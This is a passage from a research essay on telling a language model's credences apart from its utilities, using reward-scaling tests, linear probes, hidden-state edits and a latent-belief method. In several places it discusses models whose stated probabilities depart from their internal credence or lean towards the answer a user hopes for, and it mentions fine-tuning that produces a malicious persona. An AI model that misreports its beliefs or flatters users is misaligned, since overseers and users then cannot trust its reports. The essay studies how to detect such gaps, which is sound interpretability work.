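To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the measurement with all the rewards ten times larger. They could also reverse the question by asking whether the claim is false, again awarding k points for a correct "yes" and 1 point for a correct "no".

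| What the edit changed | Switching point, original rewards | Switching point, rewards ten times larger | Switching point, reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Credence, from 0.20 to 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A bonus of 0.4 for saying "yes" | 2 | 3.8 | None: always "yes" |
| Double value for a right "yes" | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Double value for points if the claim is true | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

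A fixed bonus matters less as the stakes grow, so the switching point moves back towards 4. Reversing the question reveals any preference tied to the word "yes", because "yes" now means the claim is false. An increased credence in the claim makes the model less likely to say "yes" to the reversed question, while both preferences for "yes" make it more likely to.

But no version of the test can distinguish an edit that doubles the model's odds on the claim from one that doubles the value of points when the claim is true. This is the original credence-utility tie, and editing a hidden state doesn't resolve it. Researchers could rule out a change in value only by assuming that the edit didn't change how much points are worth when the claim is true relative to when it is false.

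A fixed bonus is a realistic possibility. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* uses a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model. At the optimum, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" equal the original model's log-odds plus the difference in expected reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. The trained model therefore chooses as if it received a bonus for "yes" equal to β times its original log-odds. If β is 0.5 and the original model answered "yes" 69% of the time, the bonus is 0.4. This result applies to rewards during training, but a model may treat points stated in a prompt differently.

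The test assumes that the model values the stated points in proportion to their number, so that the tenfold increase multiplies their value to the model by ten. It also assumes that stating the stakes doesn't change the model's credence and that the edit doesn't change how the model interprets the stakes. The model's choices must follow expected utility closely enough to show a clear switching point, and the bonus must stay the same size while the stakes grow.

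Smolin and Wilder use a different formula for choice, in which that last assumption fails. The log-odds of acting equal

α + β·[log-odds of the credence − log-odds of the stated threshold],

where β now measures how strongly the model responds to the threshold. Only the ratio between the stakes enters, through the threshold, so larger rewards don't shrink the constant leaning α. Its effect is the same as multiplying the credence's odds by e^(α/β) at every threshold. For a model like this, only reversing the question could separate a leaning towards "yes" from a higher credence.

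The study's results suggest that the other assumptions are safer for the most capable models, since weaker models often required a higher credence to act when the same decision was described as a bet. However, the study took the numerical scale of its credences from the probabilities that models stated, so it doesn't measure credence independently of output.

Kumaran and colleagues edited hidden states under one fixed abstention prompt, and varied the confidence threshold in a separate part of the experiment without edits. Varying the threshold while editing hidden states would show whether an edit moved the switching point by the same odds at every threshold, as a change in credence should.

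### Equal credences that respond differently to evidence

Even a correct reading of a model's current credence doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5. One more head raises the probability to 0.60 in the first case and to 0.51 in the second.

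In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In the main comparison, a model saw either a record of 64 coin tosses or just the total numbers of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence, so an ideal reasoner would treat them alike.

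The researchers selected cases in which the record and the summary produced estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran locally, the estimates moved apart. Four of those models changed their estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after a summary as after a record. The fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after a record as after a summary. Across all nine models and two ways of asking, the models gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations when they were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than the smallest models'.

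The amount of evidence behind a credence doesn't affect the inference from credence to utility for a single decision, because expected utility depends only on the current credence. But ignoring it can mislead someone who watches a series of decisions. Suppose two models both have a credence of 0.5 in heads, one based on little evidence and the other on a lot, and are offered a bet worth taking at any credence above 0.55. Both refuse. After one more head, the model with little evidence accepts and the other still refuses. An observer who assumed that their credences were still equal would conclude that they valued the bet differently.

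The model's apparent belief also depended on how Li and colleagues asked for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing a record of 64 tosses from 25% to 75% heads raised the probability of heads as the next word by about 0.37, but raised the model's estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses by only about 1. A probe fitted to one of these outputs could disagree sharply with a probe fitted to the other, and it isn't obvious which would measure the model's credence.

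Li and colleagues propose that the models re-read the text each time they answer instead of keeping a count of the evidence. When three of the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 observations in either form. The flight experiment gives this account some support. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which earlier tokens the Bayes-trained model could use. Its accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it could still look back over all the earlier rounds, and to 0.56 when it had to pass a running belief from one round to the next.

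When a belief is injected by editing hidden states, no text supports it. Li and colleagues added a vector to the hidden states at the end of a record of tosses, which changed the model's prediction as much as a different record would have. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the injected change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42% of the difference between two real records. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. The injected change persisted after a neutral passage of the same length, so the new evidence had removed most of it.

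An edit can therefore produce the right answer without creating a state that behaves like the corresponding belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their injected beliefs only on the next recommendation, so nobody knows how well those beliefs would have persisted over further rounds. The result may also depend on the kind of model. In Qwen3.8-27B, where most layers carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier text, an edit across 16 positions kept 40% of its effect after the new tosses, compared with 29% for a real record.

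## Whether choosing the probe's target brings the ambiguity back

A linear probe returns a weighted sum of hidden-state activations, and researchers decide whether to call it the model's credence. They turned to probes because many pairs of credences and utilities can explain the same choices. If a hidden state also fits many descriptions, a sceptic can say that the probe has only moved the ambiguity from explaining the model's choices to labelling the probe's output.

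The objection combines three separate claims:

- The labels for a probe's fitting data may coincide with labels for something else (aliasing), so the fit cannot show which of the two the probe measures.
- A hidden state may carry several belief-like variables at once, such as what is true, what a named person thinks and what answer the task calls for. Nothing in the decoding marks one of them as the model's own belief.
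- There may be no fact about what a model believes beyond whichever overall interpretation of it works best, in which case a probe has nothing further to find.

### Labels that coincide

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point to probes of networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results depending on whether they labelled the squares as black or white or relative to the player whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede raise the same worry about truth labels, which may coincide with what is reasonable or widely believed.

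Researchers can respond by finding cases where the candidate targets differ, such as the rival trials in the secret-bit game. They can't do this for the credence-utility tie, because the sceptical model and the cautious model would always choose the same option. In this respect, the ambiguity in a probe's target is smaller than the original one.

This reply works less well when the intended target is credence rather than truth. Take the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which is false but popular. A probe for truth should score it low, and a probe for common opinion should score it high. A probe for the model's credence could do either, depending on whether the model has absorbed the misconception. A high score therefore counts against the probe tracking truth, but the probe could still be tracking either common opinion or credence. Researchers can look up the truth and survey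 opinion, but they have no label for the model's credence.

Friedman and Duede raise a harder case, the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief depends on evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, since an accepted claim also influences outputs, appears across many subjects and has to be fairly consistent with other accepted claims.

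Their distinction does suggest a test. Researchers could change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. A credence probe's output should change only when the evidence changes. But a statement about stakes can itself be evidence. A warning that mistakes would have serious consequences may suggest that the question is tricky, so a model could reasonably become less confident after reading it. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. They conclude that work on hidden states has to start from careful observation of behaviour across many contexts.

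### Several beliefs in one hidden state

A probe may succeed for each of two labels even when the labels disagree. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Each story ended with a statement about the situation, and the researchers gave each statement two labels.

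| Story | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They fitted linear probes to the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many heads, especially in the middle layers, accurately encoded what was true in the story. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both, so a single four-way probe could distinguish all the combinations in the table.

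Zhu and colleagues describe the first variable as the model's own belief, but they labeled it with what an all-knowing observer of the story would accept. If the model had misunderstood the story, its own belief would have been wrong, but the label would still have been the observer's. The experiment shows that the model represents two viewpoints. Calling one of them the model's own depends on also assuming that the model believes the narrator and follows the story correctly.

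Requiring that the model use the representation might provide the missing distinction, since a model's own belief should guide what it does. Zhu and colleagues added or subtracted directions in the attention heads' outputs and asked the model what the character believed. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy when the character noticed | Accuracy when the character did not |
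|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Add a random direction | 97% | 33% |
| Add "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Subtract "it is true in the story" | 84% | 49% |
| Add "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

The unedited model usually answered as if characters knew facts they could not have known. Adding the direction for a mistaken belief doubled its accuracy on questions about what such characters believed, but lowered it somewhat on other questions. The same edit raised accuracy from 30% to 41% when the model predicted what mistaken characters would do. The model therefore uses this direction, or something close to it, even though the direction represents someone else's mistake. A model can use a variable that isn't its own belief, because to predict what Noor will say, it needs a variable for what Noor thinks.

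Researchers would have to check which decisions each variable affects. Suppose someone with a nut allergy asks whether it is safe to drink from the pitcher. The model's answer should depend on what it takes to be true, while its prediction of what Noor will tell the customer should depend on what Noor thinks. Editing the model's own credence should therefore change the safety advice but, if Noor saw nothing, leave the prediction about Noor unchanged. Zhu and colleagues asked only about the characters, so their results do not include this comparison.

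Some edits to factual knowledge do spread to other decisions in this way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit had only some of the effects of a changed belief. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.

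Chalmers distinguishes two principles for deciding what an internal state represents. The first looks at what the state carries information about, and the second at the processing and behaviour it drives. Probes rely mainly on the first principle and interventions on the second. He reports a widespread view that neither is a complete theory, since the first works poorly for abstract concepts and the second often leaves several interpretations open. He also points out that a model can have different attitudes to the same proposition. It may judge that an earthquake has happened, suppose that it has, or have it as a goal, and a probe that detects the proposition does not by itself identify the attitude.

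Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing beliefs from other attitudes by their standard of correctness, which a probe alone could not determine. Believing something false is a mistake in a way that imagining it is not. They argue that when a model is trained only to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help with that prediction. A false but simpler picture of the world might meet that standard better than a true one. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, which would make them beliefs.

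If this is right, the same truth direction could carry beliefs in one model and not in another, even with identical probe readings, because the two models were trained differently. This complicates measuring output preferences, since the training that rewards truthful answers usually rewards helpful and agreeable ones too. On this view, a model's answers become less reliable evidence of its beliefs during the same stage of training in which it acquires them.

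### The assumption about easy facts

Researchers usually decide which of several variables is the model's belief by assuming that the model is right about easy facts and choosing the direction that matches those facts. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this assumption to the principle of charity, which underlies their comparison with an unknown language. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must treat a speaker as mostly right to make sense of the speaker's beliefs.

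Charity picks out one of the many directions that can be read from a hidden state, the one that makes the model right about Paris. State-independent utility plays a similar part in choice theory, where it picks out one of the many credences that fit the insurance decisions of the paralysed man's wife. In both cases the data can show that no candidate satisfies the assumption, but they cannot show that a candidate that satisfies it is correct.

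Charity is the more plausible assumption for a language model. It would be hard to explain how a model answers thousands of geography questions correctly if it had no idea where cities were. By contrast, what we know about training gives us reason to doubt that a model values every right answer equally.

But charity also achieves less, because easy facts leave the scale of a probe open, while state-independence yields an exact credence for each claim. The table gives three possible scales for the same probe. The first row takes the square root of the odds in the middle row, and the last row squares them. The final column applies the earlier formula to a model that switches to "yes" when the reward for a correct "yes" quadruples.

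| Scale | Easy truth | Easy falsehood | Contested claim | Its negation | Inferred value of a right "no" relative to a right "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Middle | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Stretched | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 64 |

On all three scales, the model is right about the easy facts, and the scores for the contested claim and its negation add up to 1. But the inferred utilities differ by a factor of eight.

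Questions with more than two possible answers can narrow down which scale is correct. Suppose exactly one of three options is right and the model has a credence of 1/3 in each. If the middle scale is correct, the scores are 1/3 each and add up to 1. On the compressed scale they would be 0.41 each and add up to 1.24, and on the stretched scale they would be 0.20 each and add up to 0.60. With three or more options, a uniform stretch or compression therefore makes the scores violate the laws of probability, and researchers can detect this without knowing which option is right.

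This test can miss a preference for the answer the user hopes for, as it did with a statement and its negation, because the scores may still add up to 1. Researchers can investigate such a preference more easily with a probe than with choices, because they can remove the user's hope from the prompt and see whether the probe's reading changes. They then have to assume that the user's hope was not evidence about the answer.

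Charity also has more than one version. David Lewis held that we should attribute to people the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this is closer to assuming that a subject is reasonable than that it is right. If a model's training text repeats a popular misconception thousands of times, we might choose a direction that represents the model as believing it under Lewis's version, but we would choose one that does not if we strictly required accuracy.

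Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy partly because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet could reasonably believe. That is a good reason for a research programme, but it concerns the researchers' interests. The objection keeps some force here because two careful researchers could examine the same hidden states, adopt different versions of charity and report different beliefs.

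### Belief as the best overall interpretation

Some philosophers would reply that this is what attributing beliefs involves. In the 1970s, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Interpretationism, which developed from this tradition, holds that to have beliefs is to be well described as having them. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), as Smolin and Wilder quote them, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that on this view a belief requires the right overall pattern of behaviour, but no particular internal counterpart.

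A strict interpretationist would reject the problem that probes are meant to solve. On this view, the sceptical model and the cautious model make the same choices, so there is no further fact about which credence is the real one. A probe reading of 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in the other would only describe a difference in mechanism. An interpretationist might still prefer the simpler description, since Goldstein and Lederman look for relatively simple sets of beliefs and desires. But simplicity would favour equal gains for right answers, which brings back the classical assumption about utility because it is convenient.

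Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role, so two systems that make the same choices can have different beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend a view of this kind in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of several theories of representation, and they cite research on hidden states as support. On their approach, a probe could in principle reveal what a model believes when its choices leave this open. However, Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence unclear on whether models use their truth representations.

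Chalmers takes a position between the two. He follows Lewis in allowing the interpreter to use internal facts, which in a language model include the weights and activations. He thinks there are several notions of belief and that arguments over which one is real are partly verbal. Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by defining "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, since it represents the temperature and has a target temperature.

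The tie still matters for the practical purposes described earlier, such as using a model's information or correcting its behaviour. For example, two models that make the same choices might respond differently to the same retraining. An interpretationist could count those responses as further behaviour, but they are not among the observed choices.

If independent measurements of a model's credence agreed, that would be evidence against the claim that belief is only a matter of interpretation. If researchers infer a credence from one set of decisions, and a probe fitted without those decisions gives the same number, a natural explanation is that a single internal quantity influences both the decisions and the probe's reading. Testing for such agreement requires a good way to infer beliefs from outputs alone.

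### One latent belief from sixteen outputs

Smolin and Wilder offer the most developed method of this kind. They assume that for each case a model has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that stands for its degree of belief, and they test whether z predicts how the model will respond to many different prompts. They applied the method to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three domains:

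- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a given player in a transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

Every case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice of range. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve stated when the model should act. Four gave a probability threshold, four offered a bet in points, and four said how bad one kind of error was relative to the other. Each threshold had a matching bet and a matching comparison of errors. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when 4m exceeds 1 − m, which happens when the credence m is above 0.2. An instruction to act above 20%, or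 to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, gives the same cutoff.

The method needs restrictions, because with no limit on how z relates to the outputs, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour. For each yes/no prompt, Smolin and Wilder assumed

log-odds of acting = a + b·(log-odds of z), with b above 0.

The model must therefore act more often as its belief rises, and it is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equal −a/b. The stated probability varies randomly around an average of z, which fixes the scale of z. The sixteen outputs must be independent given z, so z must account for all the dependence among them.

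Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b on one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. In each test case they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together.

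In the more demanding zero-shot tests, Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed the domain and the wording together. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. A flexible statistical summary of one task would be unlikely to transfer this well, so the results are good evidence that something belief-like organises these models' outputs.

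Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. This is some evidence that the models did not favour acting in particular cases for reasons unrelated to how likely the claim was. Such a preference would have shifted a model's decisions in those cases together, and a second number could have captured the shift. A preference of the same strength in every case would not show up, because the constant a would absorb it. The prompts also did little to encourage agreeable answers, so the result may not carry over to settings where training rewards agreement.

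### Payoffs that the model must adopt

Within this method, decisions alone still can't separate credences from utilities. Multiplying the odds of every credence z by four and lowering each utility term a by b·ln 4 leaves the predicted decisions unchanged. Only the model's stated probability rules out the new values, and that probability is itself a model output.

The twelve prompts with stated stakes provide a second way to fix the scale only if the model adopts the payoffs in the prompt, even though the strongest models follow the stated thresholds closely. Suppose a model weights the loss of a point four times as heavily as the prompt specifies. For the bet that wins 4 or loses 1, it compares 4m with 4(1 − m) and accepts only above 0.5. If it also understates its odds by a factor of four, it reports 0.2 when its credence is 0.5. An observer would then see the model accept the bet exactly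 when its stated probability exceeds 0.2, as the instructions require.

Such a model would also have to apply the understated number when the prompt includes a probability threshold, which makes it a rather contrived alternative explanation. The agreement between thresholds, bets and costs rules out simpler distortions, such as a dislike of gambling that affects only bets. But every prompt required written reasoning before the answer, so a model could write down a probability and apply the stated rule to it. The method would then recover the written number, even if training had shifted that number away from the model's credence.

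An interpretationist can accept this result because the inferred belief predicts behaviour, and the contrived rival adds no further predictions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs need a particular kind of internal state. For a representationalist, the method gives a precise target to compare with a probe.

### Agreement and conflict with a probe

Suppose a model's outputs imply a credence of 0.2 that a patient has kidney disease, and a probe also reads 0.2. How much this agreement supports either number depends on how researchers fitted the probe. If they fitted it to the model's stated probabilities, agreement is almost guaranteed. If they fitted it to patients' actual diagnoses, the two numbers may agree because both approximate the real frequency of the disease among similar patients. A probe fitted to easy facts about other subjects, with its scale checked on questions with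 three or more answers, would provide much stronger evidence because it could not have learned the number it is used to check.

Now suppose the probe reads 0.8. The model might have a credence of 0.8 and an output preference that makes it report and act on 0.2, which is the discovery that probes are supposed to make possible. The probe's scale might be wrong, or it might be tracking something else, such as what a cautious doctor would say. The pattern across patients can help to decide:

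- If the odds differ by the same factor everywhere, a badly set constant in the probe is the obvious suspect, although a uniform preference would look the same.
- If the two numbers differ only when the user hopes for a particular answer, an output preference becomes more likely, provided that the hope carries no information about the patient.
- If they differ mainly on questions where experts and the public disagree, the probe has probably found somebody else's opinion.

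Adding the probe's direction to the model's hidden state could test the probe further. If the direction carries the model's credence, this should shift all sixteen outputs as a change in z would, moving the decisions and the stated probability by matching amounts. A change in the model's leaning towards acting, or in how much it values points when the claim is true, would move the decisions but not the stated probability. Earlier interventions on choices could not distinguish this change in value from a change in credence. The stated probability can distinguish them only if the model reports honestly, so the test replaces an assumption about utility with one about reporting.

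Combining the two methods therefore reduces the ambiguity without removing it. Choices alone fit any credence between 0 and 1 equally well, without assuming any special features in the model. When both methods support a credence, a model with a different credence would have to distort its stated probabilities, compensate for this in twelve kinds of decision, and shift the reading of a probe that researchers fitted on unrelated facts by the same amount. Such a model is possible, but researchers would need some reason from its training to expect one.

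### Whose belief the probe measures

Even when a probe reads a credence correctly, that credence has to belong to something. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation. Another is the hardware, but successive steps of one conversation may run in different cities, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. A third is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers has elsewhere defended "threads", which continue even if the company switches models partway through a conversation.

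Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance as a strong candidate because a conversation has more internal continuity than its transcript. When a model processes a token, attention retrieves information that the model computed at earlier positions but did not output. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

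They also argue for taking personas seriously as possible holders of beliefs. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, for instance, can produce a broadly malicious character that appears in unrelated conversations, and researchers have found directions in hidden states that organise such characters. A belief might belong to a persona within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears.

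Whether there is an output preference to explain can depend on who holds the beliefs. Suppose a model plays a flat-earther and a probe gives "the earth is round" a high score. If the beliefs belong to the model, it believes the earth is round but prefers to deny it. If they belong to the persona, the denial is sincere and the probe has measured the wrong subject. The "quirky" models raise the same question, since both Alice's correct answers and Bob's mistakes remained readable from their hidden states.

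Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs vary between conversations with the same model. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain, sampled five passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the passages. In a related test, decisions made after one passage helped predict the probabilities stated after another, but decisions made after the same passage usually predicted them better. A model's belief about a case is thus partly shared across conversations and partly specific to each one.

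Using a probe reading from a different conversation can distort the inferred utilities. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to a credence of 0.8 in "yes" in one conversation and 0.5 in another, and in the second it switches to "yes" when the reward for a right "yes" reaches four times its original size. With the correct credence of 0.5, the inferred value of a right "no" is 4 times that of a right "yes" at the original reward. With the reading from the first conversation, it would be 16 times, which would attribute to the model a much stronger preference for a right "no" than it has. Researchers therefore have to take the reading and record the choice in the same conversation, after the same reasoning and with the model in the same role.
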